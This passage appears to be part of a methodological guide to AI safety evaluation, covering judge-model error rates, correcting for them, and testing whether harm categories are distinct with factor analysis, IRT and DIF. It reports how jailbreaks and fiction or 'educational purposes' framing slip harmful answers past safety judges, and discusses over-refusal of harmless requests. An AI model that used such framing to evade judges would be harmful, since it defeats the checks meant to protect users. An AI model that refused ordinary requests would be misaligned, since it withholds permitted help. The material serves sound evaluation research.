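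All 859 responses came from only 15 original prompts, too few to measure the judges' errors in each of the benchmark's 11 hazard categories. MLCommons also used the reference set to choose between judges, and a judge chosen this way tends to score better on that set than on new responses. It is safer to set some labelled responses aside until the choice is final.

The human labels also contain mistakes. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers reread 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They overturned the human label in 18 cases, so about a fifth of the judge's apparent errors were human ones. But this review could only improve the judge's figures, because it left out responses on which the judge and the first labeller made the same mistake. Rereading a random sample of the agreements as well would be fairer. *From Self-Confidence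 to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that without reliable labels, a judge's error rates measure agreement with the annotator, not correctness.

### Error rates by category

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five chatbots that can draw on retrieved documents. Three widely used safety judges rated every response. LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66, while ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48. The judges' overall results look similar, but their results for individual categories do not:

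| Share of responses flagged | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

An evaluator who used only ShieldGemma would conclude that these chatbots almost never help with fraud. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so it may be applying rules that don't cover fraud. Evaluators can catch this kind of mismatch before testing by comparing the judge's definitions with their own codebook.

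Incident classification has the same problem. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 reported incidents into 20 categories of security risk, or mark them as out of scope. A reviewer then classified a sample by hand, deciding on each incident before seeing the models' votes. Precision, the share of incidents filed under a category that belong there, ranged from 93% for prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that take over a model) to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models search.

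The three models' most informative disagreements were over deepfakes. A fake political video can fit three of the taxonomy's categories, because it is misinformation, it uses AI as a weapon, and it may get past a safety filter by using video instead of text. The count for each category therefore depends partly on which label a model tends to assign. Human reviewers struggled with these cases too, so a better model would probably not help. Comparing the labels from different models is an easy way to find such cases for a person to read.

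The precision checks covered only security incidents, not the 342 incidents from a database of wider AI harms, so the models' accuracy on those 342 is unknown.

### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Many evaluators run several judges and take a majority vote. This helps if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of violations. If their misses are unrelated, the majority misses only about 10%. If all three miss the same violations, the majority still misses 20%, even though the judges agree perfectly on those violations.

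Language models may well share blind spots, since they learn from similar text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as unsafe when at least two of their three judges flagged it. They read responses that answered harmful questions accurately but passed the vote, and found some that the judges probably should have flagged, typically about historical events and nonviolent crimes. In other responses that passed, the chatbot said the information was for educational purposes only and then went into detail. To find such failures, somebody has to read responses that every judge passed.

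### Comparing a judge with people

A common test is whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, applied it to a language model that searches incident databases. For each incident, the model decides whether the right kind of system or person was involved and whether the harm in question occurred. These are the average kappas:

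| Topic and question | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles: full match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Self-driving vehicles: right subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Self-driving vehicles: injury or damage | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots and self-harm: full match | 0.81 | 0.68 |

On the first topic, the model seems to outperform people overall, but it does much worse at recognising whether there was an injury or damage, which is what the search is meant to count. The evidence for both findings is weak because the model ran only once and only three people rated the vehicle incidents, which gives three pairs of people and three pairs of a person and the model to compare. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check and say it has negligible statistical power.

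Even a large study with such results would not establish that the judge is valid. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses break the rules. Two people each miss 20 violations and wrongly flag 20 acceptable responses, all at random. Their kappa is about 0.60, and both report the correct rate of 10% because their errors cancel out. A judge makes no false alarms but misses all 20 violations written as fiction. Its kappa with each person is about 0.68, higher than the kappa between the two people. It makes fewer errors than either person, but they are all misses, so its labels give a rate of 8%. It will also pass any chatbot that gives bomb-making instructions only in the form of a short story.

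MIT's AI Incident Tracker relies on a similar comparison. The company Arcola AI runs the language model pipeline that rates the severity of each incident's harms. According to MIT, the pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not yet been published. A model can meet this standard and still be less accurate than either expert. If two experts each give the right yes-or-no answer 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree with each other 68% of the time, so a model that matched a correct consensus equally often would be right only 68% of the time.

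MIT has used spot-checks to improve the pipeline and expects some misclassifications to remain. It also warns that the underlying reports are voluntary and vary in quality, and asks readers to treat trends as indicative. This caution seems right because the pipeline's error rates for each category are not yet public.

A model can also put a report in the right category but misjudge how many cases it covers. Mengesha and colleagues' model found 12 reports from 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. It had counted two for 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from two reports that did not describe individual cases: a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. The researchers found the problem by reading the matched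 reports, and would have missed it if they had checked only the category labels.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can correct its totals. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The old version of a chatbot breaks the rules in 10% of its responses, and the new version in 2%. With 1,000 responses from each, the judge produces these results:

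| Version | True violations | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 80 | 45 | 12.5% |
| New | 20 | 16 | 49 | 6.5% |

Violations have fallen by four fifths, but the observed rate has only about halved. Three quarters of the new version's flagged responses are false alarms, so a developer who retrained the chatbot on them would mostly teach it to refuse acceptable requests. A manager who released only models with an observed rate below 8% would in effect require a true rate below 4%.

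The observed rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the share of acceptable responses times the false alarm rate. Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new version, that is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. The formula dates from 1978 and was first used for medical screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapt it to judge models and add a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the test and the judge's error rates.

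That extra uncertainty can be large. With a reference set of 100 violating and 100 acceptable responses, the 95% margin of error on the corrected 2% is about six percentage points. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate, because nearly all the chatbot's responses are acceptable and a small error in the false alarm rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the reference set would call for roughly seven acceptable responses for each violating one here, which reduces the margin to just under five points.

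People could instead rate 200 randomly chosen responses from the new version without using the judge, and the margin would be about two points. When violations are rare, a judge needs very high specificity to give a more precise estimate than the human labels used to check it. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly.

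In return, evaluators can reuse the judge's error rates for many chatbots without new human labels, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, provided the rates stay the same. Comparisons are also more precise than single scores, because an error in the estimated specificity shifts both versions' corrected rates equally. With the evenly split reference set, the margin of error on the eight-point fall is about 3.5 points, so the improvement is clear even though each version's rate is uncertain.

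### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. This assumption can fail if the new model writes differently. In the next table, the evaluator always corrects with the original values of 80% and 95%.

| What happened | True rate | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| New version violates as often but hides it in fiction, and sensitivity falls to 50% | 10% | 9.5% | 6% |
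| New version is safer but discusses hazards more openly, and specificity falls to 90% | 2% | 11.4% | 8.5% |

In the second row, the evaluator reports an improvement that did not happen. In the third, most of a real improvement disappears.

Correcting for judge error fails badly on the jailbreak benchmark. The judges flagged 11.1% of responses to ordinary prompts and 18.7% of responses to jailbreaks. But they flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses in the reference set, and at that error rate they should flag at least 37.9% of responses even from a perfectly safe chatbot. The correction formula gives impossible true rates of −59% and −42%, so the error rates from the reference set cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. One possible reason is that the reference set contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

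MLCommons says the absolute rates are not precise estimates. As with AILuminate, it relies on comparison with a reference system to offset some of the judges' errors. Yet three of the eight chatbots appeared safer under attack than without one, which could happen if the judges' errors differ between the two conditions. MLCommons was right to withhold each chatbot's scores by hazard category because it could not give them proper margins of error.

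A safer method is to have people rate a random sample of each new model's responses. If the judge flags 6.5% of the sample and people find violations in 2%, the evaluator subtracts 4.5 percentage points from the judge's rate for the full test. This works even if the judge's error rates have changed, but it requires new human labels for every model. The sample must be random because, as Lee and colleagues show, this kind of correction becomes biased if violations are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, as would happen if someone had picked out interesting cases.

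Replacing the judge takes less work because the evaluator can run the new judge on the existing reference set without more human labeling. The evaluator should do the same whenever a provider updates the model behind the judge. But new kinds of prompts need new labels. MLCommons added two jailbreak methods after it had frozen its reference set, so it has no measured error rates for either.

When a new model is tested, even a small labelled sample can show whether the judge's earlier error rates still hold. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual test for models that read both images and text, compares its judge's ratings with human ratings separately for three model families and finds consistently high agreement. If agreement had dropped for one family, the evaluator would have known which scores to recheck by hand.

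## Testing whether the categories are distinct

Two categories in a codebook may carry much the same information even when people and judges apply the codebook accurately. Categories can overlap in three ways, and each needs its own test.

| Kind of overlap | In the running example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Two definitions admit the same case | A written threat fits both violent and nonviolent crime | Table of the categories that raters confuse |
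| Two harms occur together | A response demeans a group and endorses attacking it | Count of responses that carry both labels |
| Two scores move together | Chatbots that do badly on hate also do badly on violent crime | Factor analysis or item response theory (IRT) |

Two categories can overlap in one way but not in others. Raters can easily tell fraud from bomb-making, and few responses involve both, but a chatbot with weak safety training will probably help with either. An evaluator who checked only whether raters confuse the two categories would miss that their scores rise and fall together across chatbots.

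### Confused labels and harms that occur together

Suppose two raters each give a single label to the 70 violating responses in the running example. They agree on the self-harm and "other" responses, and label the remaining 54 like this:

| | Rater B: violent crime | Rater B: nonviolent crime | Rater B: hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: violent crime | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater A: nonviolent crime | 9 | 21 | 0 |
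| Rater A: hate | 4 | 0 | 10 |

In nine of the ten disagreements between violent and nonviolent crime, rater B chose violent crime, so rater B probably has a broader idea of violence. The four responses that rater A labeled hate and rater B labeled violent crime are harder to interpret. The definitions may overlap, or each response may contain two harms, in which case both raters are right and the single-label rule causes the disagreement.

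To distinguish overlapping definitions from harms that occur together, the evaluator can let raters apply every label that fits and mark the words that justify each one. If the same sentence justifies two labels, their definitions overlap. If one sentence demeans a group and another recommends attacking that group, two harms occurred together.

Co-occurrence needs two percentages, one for each category, because they can differ widely. Suppose that among 1,000 violating responses, raters label 100 as hate speech and 40 as discrimination, and 36 carry both labels. If the labels were independent, about four responses would carry both. Here, 90% of the responses labeled discrimination are also labeled hate speech, but only 36% of those labeled hate speech are also labeled discrimination. A report that the two categories "frequently co-occur" could be referring to either percentage.

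The figures also depend on where the responses came from. People who write test prompts often try to provoke the worst possible answer, and the worst answers tend to be harmful in several ways at once. In responses to ordinary users, the same harms may occur separately.

### Why similar wording is weak evidence

Some developers look for overlap in the text itself. They use a language model to turn each prompt or category name into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then run an algorithm that groups nearby embeddings. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on how models refuse requests, uses this method to combine the risk categories of many safety datasets. It notes that the groups can vary between runs because one step involves randomness.

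*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) applies clustering to the prompts of several benchmarks and finds six clusters with a silhouette score of 0.472. For each prompt, the silhouette is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and *b* is the average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and 0 means that the prompts sit on the border between two. At 0.472, a typical prompt is about half as far from its own cluster as from the next one. The paper treats this as empirical evidence that the harm categories are distinct.

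The clustering shows that people use different words in prompts about different harms. "Which painkillers are fatal in a large dose?" could be about self-harm, murder or pharmacology coursework. A racist joke and a rule for rejecting job applicants with foreign names have almost no words in common, although both discriminate. The clusters may also partly reflect who wrote the prompts, since one of the datasets concentrates on privacy and another on self-harm. The algorithm also draws its clusters to be compact, so a decent silhouette score is partly a result of the method.

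Clustering is a low-effort way to find duplicate prompts and pairs of categories that a person should compare. It can't show whether models respond similarly to prompts about two harms, because it doesn't use their responses.

### Factor analysis

An evaluator needs results from many chatbots to test whether category scores move together. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between categories and looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could explain them. A category's loading on a factor measures how closely the two are related. If a single factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between any two categories should equal the product of their loadings on it.

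Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for hate, 0.8 for violent crime, and 0.3 each for privacy and defamation. Hate and violent crime should then correlate at 0.72, and privacy and defamation at only 0.09. If privacy and defamation instead correlate at 0.6, they have something else in common, and the analyst needs a second factor.

Noise makes categories look more distinct than they are. Two categories that measure the same tendency will correlate at only about 0.6 if each score has a reliability of 0.6. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, simulated chatbots that differed in just one underlying trait. The main dimension accounted for 24% of the variation with one response to each prompt and 73% with ten.

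Small samples also make correlations imprecise. A correlation of 0.7 across twenty chatbots has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.87, so the two categories could be anything from loosely related to near duplicates.

### Item response theory

Comparing category averages has another weakness, which is that prompts differ in difficulty. If chatbots pass 90% of self-harm prompts and 60% of privacy prompts, the two categories may measure different tendencies, or the privacy prompts may simply be harder. IRT separates these possibilities by modelling every prompt individually. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a chatbot passes a prompt is

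P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the chatbot's ability, meaning its tendency to respond safely. The prompt's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a chatbot has a 50% chance of passing. The prompt's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. Analysts usually set the scale so that ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Chatbot's ability | Prompt A (*a* = 2, *b* = 0) | Prompt B (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0) | Prompt C (*a* = 2, *b* = 2) |
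|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 38% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 12% |

Prompt A separates these three chatbots well. Prompt B is equally difficult, but its result depends much more on luck. Prompt C is too hard for all three and would be more useful for comparing safer chatbots. In practice, nobody knows these numbers beforehand, so software estimates them all together from the table of passes and fails.

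The formula assumes that a single ability lies behind every response. Multidimensional IRT allows several:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*S*)), where *S* is the sum of *a*ₖ(θₖ − *b*ₖ) over all the abilities *k*

Suppose a prompt asks for the full lyrics of a song. It has a discrimination of 0.5 on refusing harmful requests and 2 on avoiding the reproduction of protected text, with both difficulties at 0. A chatbot with an ability of 1 on the first and −1 on the second gets *S* = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which gives it an 18% chance of passing. A chatbot with the reverse abilities has an 82% chance. Each chatbot's abilities average 0, so a single score could rate the two as equally safe.

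In an exploratory analysis, every prompt can depend on every ability, and the analyst interprets the abilities afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst assigns prompts to abilities in advance, for example by harm category, and tests how well those assignments predict the results. A confirmatory analysis therefore tests a taxonomy more directly.

### Differential item functioning

If a set of prompts measures only one ability, two chatbots with equal ability should have the same chance of passing each prompt, whoever built them. When groups matched on ability still differ on an item, that item shows differential item functioning (DIF). The usual example from education is a maths question about baseball, which is easier for American pupils than for British pupils who are equally good at maths.

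The Mantel-Haenszel method, a common test, sorts chatbots into bands of similar ability and compares two groups' odds of passing a prompt within each band. If, in one band, 10 of 12 chatbots from one developer pass and 3 of 6 from another do, the odds are 5 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 5. The method then pools these comparisons across bands.

DIF is common when evaluators translate a test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares other languages with English and finds DIF in an average of 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of maths problems, and 31.8% of those in MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Zhang and colleagues studied translated jailbreak prompts and traced some of the largest differences to severe mistranslations. Evaluators can use DIF to find the items they should read, but not to learn what is wrong with them.

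### The HarmBench audit

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, averages results from five datasets into a single safety score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether any part of it measures a single construct, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the datasets seemed to target that construct, but nearly every model passed nearly every item in three of them. That left HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%.

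The audit covered 81 models and 398 items. Two judge models had scored each response, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave it full marks. HarmBench sorts its items by type of request and by subject. The types are direct requests (199 items), requests with a longer context (99) and requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100). The subjects are seven harm domains, including cybercrime, harassment and copyright, so copyright appears in both groupings.

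Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several IRT models to the rest, and checked how well each model predicted the hidden responses. They repeated this with five random splits. Their main measure of prediction error was log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the IRT model gave to the actual response. Guessing 50% every time gives a log-loss of 0.693. The last column of the table converts log-loss into a typical value of *p*.

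| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical *p* |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, all items equally discriminating | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, three parameters per item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten abilities, exploratory | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three abilities, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one per harm domain | 0.255 | 77% |

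The 0.470 in the first row overstates the case against a single ability. The model in the second row is a special case of the one in the first, so the first-row model should fit the data at least as well. According to the published fit statistics, it fitted much worse, even on the responses used to estimate it, so the software probably missed the best solution. Stewart and colleagues also make a fairer comparison, with the three-parameter model at 0.322, whose third parameter is a minimum chance of passing. The model with three abilities still did better on all five splits.

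In the audit, a statistical model with seven abilities predicted the responses almost no better than one with three, and it required 324 more parameters. Sorting the items by HarmBench's seven subjects predicted model behavior about as well as sorting them by how the user asked. Both groupings kept copyright items separate.

#### Copyright as the outlier

Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785. Copyright correlated at only 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual requests. In the seven-ability version, correlations among the other harm domains were often between 0.65 and 0.85, while copyright's correlations with them ranged from 0.34 to 0.64.

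Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright items depend mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that hasn't memorised a novel can't recite it, even if it complies with the request. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) leaves HarmBench's copyright items out of its safety tests because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them. Its preferred explanation is that the models' safety training lacked good copyright examples. Under either explanation, a copyright score is a poor guide to whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

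Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright items and compared a one-ability model with a two-ability model. The second ability reduced log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, an improvement of about one percentage point in typical *p*. The two-ability model did better on all five splits, but most of the separation in the full dataset seems to come from copyright. The only one-ability model in this comparison was also the two-parameter type that had fitted so badly before. The evidence that direct and contextual requests measure different things is fairly weak, and Stewart and colleagues don't claim that it establishes two constructs.

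#### Differences between developers

The DIF analysis compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. To set a strict threshold, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets with no DIF and flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded the largest statistic in at least 95% of the simulated datasets. They also ran a logistic regression test, which doesn't need ability bands.

| Abilities used to match models | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
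|---|---|---|
| One overall | 13 | 17 |
| Three, by type of request | 1 | 2 |
| Seven, by harm domain | 2 | 5 |

Most of the flags disappeared when models were compared on equal terms within one type of request. In the seven-domain version, cybercrime accounted for both Mantel-Haenszel flags and four of the five from logistic regression. Comparing closed models with open-weight ones produced no flags, although their average pass rates were 77.6% and 50.7%, respectively. A large gap in safety is not DIF if the gap on every item is what the models' abilities would predict.

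The number of flags may have fallen from 13 to 1 because the overall score mixes abilities on which the two developers have different strengths. But matching models on copyright ability also removes any real difference between the developers in how they handle copyright, so the fall does not show that the developers are equally safe on each type of request. The overall matching also probably relied on the badly fitting two-parameter model, and if so, some of the 13 flags may come from poor matching.

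#### Limits of the audit

The 81 models are those that happened to be on the leaderboard, and many are closely related. For example, the 11 Anthropic models include two pairs that differ only in whether extended thinking was on. So an extra "ability" might partly reflect model family. The results also depend on HELM's two judges and the strict pass mark, and Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring.

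In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable results for items and rankings when there are few models or the models' abilities are unevenly distributed. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference, one of the four methods in that study. Their evidence against a single construct is good because it held up across several kinds of IRT model, but their estimates for individual items deserve less trust.

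Zhang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that safety is mainly one-dimensional. They tested 61 chatbot configurations on prompts from 18 harm categories in ten languages. The largest dimension in their data was 7.37 times as important as the next, above the cutoff of 3. On a second dataset, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

Those 61 configurations came from far fewer models, run at different settings. Sixteen were versions of Grok, which had the highest failure rates in the study. One family that fails in every category will make all the categories correlate. But HarmBench's categories also correlate fairly strongly once copyright is excluded, so the two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. Refusing dangerous requests may well be largely one tendency in current models, with exceptions where a response also depends on something else.

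### Three factors across eight benchmarks

In a larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

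| Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned judge model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Judge model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
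| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text similarity | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Safe handling of health questions | String matching | Contextual harm |

The first factor is convincing. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so running both adds little. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, because models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones.

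The third factor may be a product of the scoring. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, which typically means checking a response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". On both benchmarks, this method would fail a model that declines in its own words and pass one that apologises and then helps. Differences in phrasing between models could therefore make the two sets of scores correlate even if the benchmarks had nothing else in common. "Contextual harm" is also an odd name for a factor that includes AdvBench, which consists of plain harmful requests.

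The rest of the table follows the same pattern. Every benchmark on the first factor uses a language model as its judge, and no other benchmark does. This doesn't undermine refusal strictness, because the benchmarks' content already gives reason to expect a trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. But each of the other factors has only two benchmarks, so the data can't separate what a benchmark measures from how it is scored.

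Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could test it without collecting new responses by having a judge model rescore the AdvBench and Health-ORSC answers and then repeating the factor analysis. If the third factor disappeared, that would show it was an effect of string matching. If the two benchmarks still grouped together, the factor would be much more credible.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, some statistical criteria favoured three factors and others two, so the researchers treat only "at least two" as a robust conclusion. In a blog post with the same title, they write that they "eyeballed carefully" the names of the factors and that the names need more validation.

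With IRT, the study could also estimate the three abilities from under 2% of the items, using three tests of 25 prompts each. When the researchers put the same number of prompts into one pooled test instead, the correlation with the full ranking of models on TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. IRT also helped catch models that the researchers had told to behave more cautiously on only some of the prompts, because these models failed easy items while passing hard ones.

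### Same name, different measurement

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that ranked models reliably enough. They adapted two ideas from social science. Convergent validity means that measures of the same concept should agree, and discriminant validity that measures of different concepts should agree less. Since few benchmarks come with a precise definition of what they measure, they assigned each one a concept, such as refusal, bias or reasoning.

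Benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently in refusal, bias and safety detection, and some correlations were near or below zero. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to general capability than to other benchmarks in their own group.

BBQ, a well-known test of bias, uses questions about two people that the text doesn't answer, such as which of two gym-goers, a man and a woman, is strong. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may just be bad at recognizing that the text doesn't give the answer. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

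Desai and colleagues also measured the effect of scoring by sorting a subset of benchmarks into multiple choice, free responses scored by exact matching, and free responses scored by a judge model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as well as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. This makes it more plausible that string matching explains the third factor in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, although it is not a direct test because the two studies used different benchmarks and formats. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) also lists formatting artefacts among the things that factor analysis can reveal behind an apparent ability.

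Refusal and over-refusal were the most clearly distinct categories. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues tested whether two separate abilities predicted responses better than one shared ability. Using two abilities improved prediction most when one benchmark measured refusal and the other measured over-refusal. As in the eight-benchmark study, models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

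### Do harm categories need to be statistically separate?

An injury researcher might reasonably wonder why these tests matter. Burns and drownings are different injuries whether or not towns with many burns also have many drownings. A health department can add them up to get a useful total without assuming the total measures a single trait, "injury-proneness". Even if the two rates were perfectly correlated, perhaps because poor towns have more of both, the department would still need separate categories because smoke alarms don't prevent drowning.

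Psychometricians call these two ways of using a score reflective and formative measurement. In reflective measurement, an underlying trait causes the responses. A pupil's arithmetic ability affects every answer on an arithmetic test, so the answers should correlate, and removing a question makes the test less precise without changing what it measures. In formative measurement, the components make up the score. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health, such as heart rate and breathing. The signs don't have to correlate, and removing one changes what the score means.

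Whether the HarmBench audit is damaging therefore depends on how people use the score. The audit undermines the reflective claim that a model tends to refuse harmful requests, but not the formative claim that it passed 75% of a list of things we want it to refuse. Stewart and colleagues accept that a mixed score can be good enough for ranking overall safety.

Anyone who uses a formative score has to justify its weights. HarmBench has 100 copyright items and 25 harassment items, so copyright counts four times as much as harassment. A model that fails only the copyright items scores 75%, the same as a model that fails only the 56 items on chemical and biological harm and 44 of the cybercrime items. Factor analysis cannot determine whether those two models are equally safe, and few people would say they are.

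The two approaches can even lead to opposite ways of scoring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard produced an incoherent measure, because OR-Bench-Hard partly cancels the other two. Reversing its scores fixed this and made the models' ranking much easier to recover from 25 prompts. But the new average measures strictness and gives models credit for refusing harmless requests. A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and answer ordinary ones should prefer the original average, or better still, two separate scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights of any combined score.

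#### What psychiatry does about overlap

Psychiatrists have faced the same question with comorbidity, the presence of two disorders in one patient. Depression and generalised anxiety disorder often occur together, for several possible reasons. Their diagnostic criteria share symptoms, including fatigue, poor sleep and difficulty concentrating, so some patients qualify for both partly because of the same complaints. One disorder may lead to the other, or both may have a common cause. People with two disorders may also be more likely to seek help, which would make the combination more common in clinics than elsewhere.

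The same explanations apply in AI evaluation. Two harm categories may share part of their definitions, hateful text may lead to discriminatory advice later in a conversation, or one weakness in safety training may cause both. Prompt writers who look for extreme responses may also make the two harms appear together more often in the sample, as recruiting patients from a clinic does with disorders. Merging the categories makes sense when their definitions overlap, but would hide useful information in the other cases.

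Two harm scores that move together need not reflect one underlying tendency. In psychiatry, the DSM-5 keeps depression and anxiety separate although they overlap, and doctors can record both. A factor model would treat the symptoms as effects of a common cause, but insomnia can also cause fatigue directly, and fatigue can cause poor concentration. Network models represent such links between symptoms, and *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from Stanford, distinguishes these models from factor models and item response theory (IRT).

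### When to merge, split or keep categories

An evaluator should therefore use the statistics to find pairs of categories worth discussing, then decide whether each pair is distinct based mainly on what people would do differently with the two categories.

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| Raters confuse two categories, and nobody would act differently on them | Merge them |
| Raters confuse two categories that call for different action | Keep both, and rewrite the definitions or add a precedence rule |
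| Two harms often occur in the same response | Keep both, and allow several labels |
| Two scores move together across models | Keep both if the harms differ in severity, victims or remedy, but don't treat two good scores as independent evidence |
| Items in one category fall on different factors | Rescore them by another method, and split the category if the separation remains and matters for a decision |
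| The result rests on a few closely related models | Change nothing yet |

Another reason to keep a category whose score is predictable from another is that the correlation only reflects how developers have trained models so far. If most of them train against hate and violent crime together, the two scores will move together. If a developer then trains heavily on hate prompts alone, the scores can diverge, and an evaluator who has dropped violent crime won't notice. To shorten the test, the evaluator can instead keep the category with fewer prompts, enough to reveal a large departure from the usual pattern.

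### A test case: hate speech and discrimination

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) faced such a decision in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* when they built GuardZoo, a dataset for testing guardrails, the models that screen other models' inputs and outputs. GuardZoo contains 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets. They first aligned the datasets' labels into 19 categories, then merged those that frequently occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15.

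They don't report how often the two categories occurred together or what threshold they used. They later relabelled the whole collection because they considered the original labels too noisy, so they presumably based the merger on labels they didn't trust. The new labels can't be used to check whether the merger was justified, because they use the 15 merged categories.

Co-occurrence was a weak reason to merge categories, because GuardZoo lets a conversation have several labels, and 35% of the 16,423 unsafe conversations do. One published example is labelled as child abuse, sexual content and unethical behaviour, which remain separate categories.

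Confusion between raters would have been a better reason to merge hate speech and discrimination. Three language models labelled every conversation, and people settled the 12,327 cases (38%) on which the models disagreed. The case for merging would be fairly strong if many of those disagreements had been about which of the two categories applied and better definitions had not helped, but the models never had to choose between the two.

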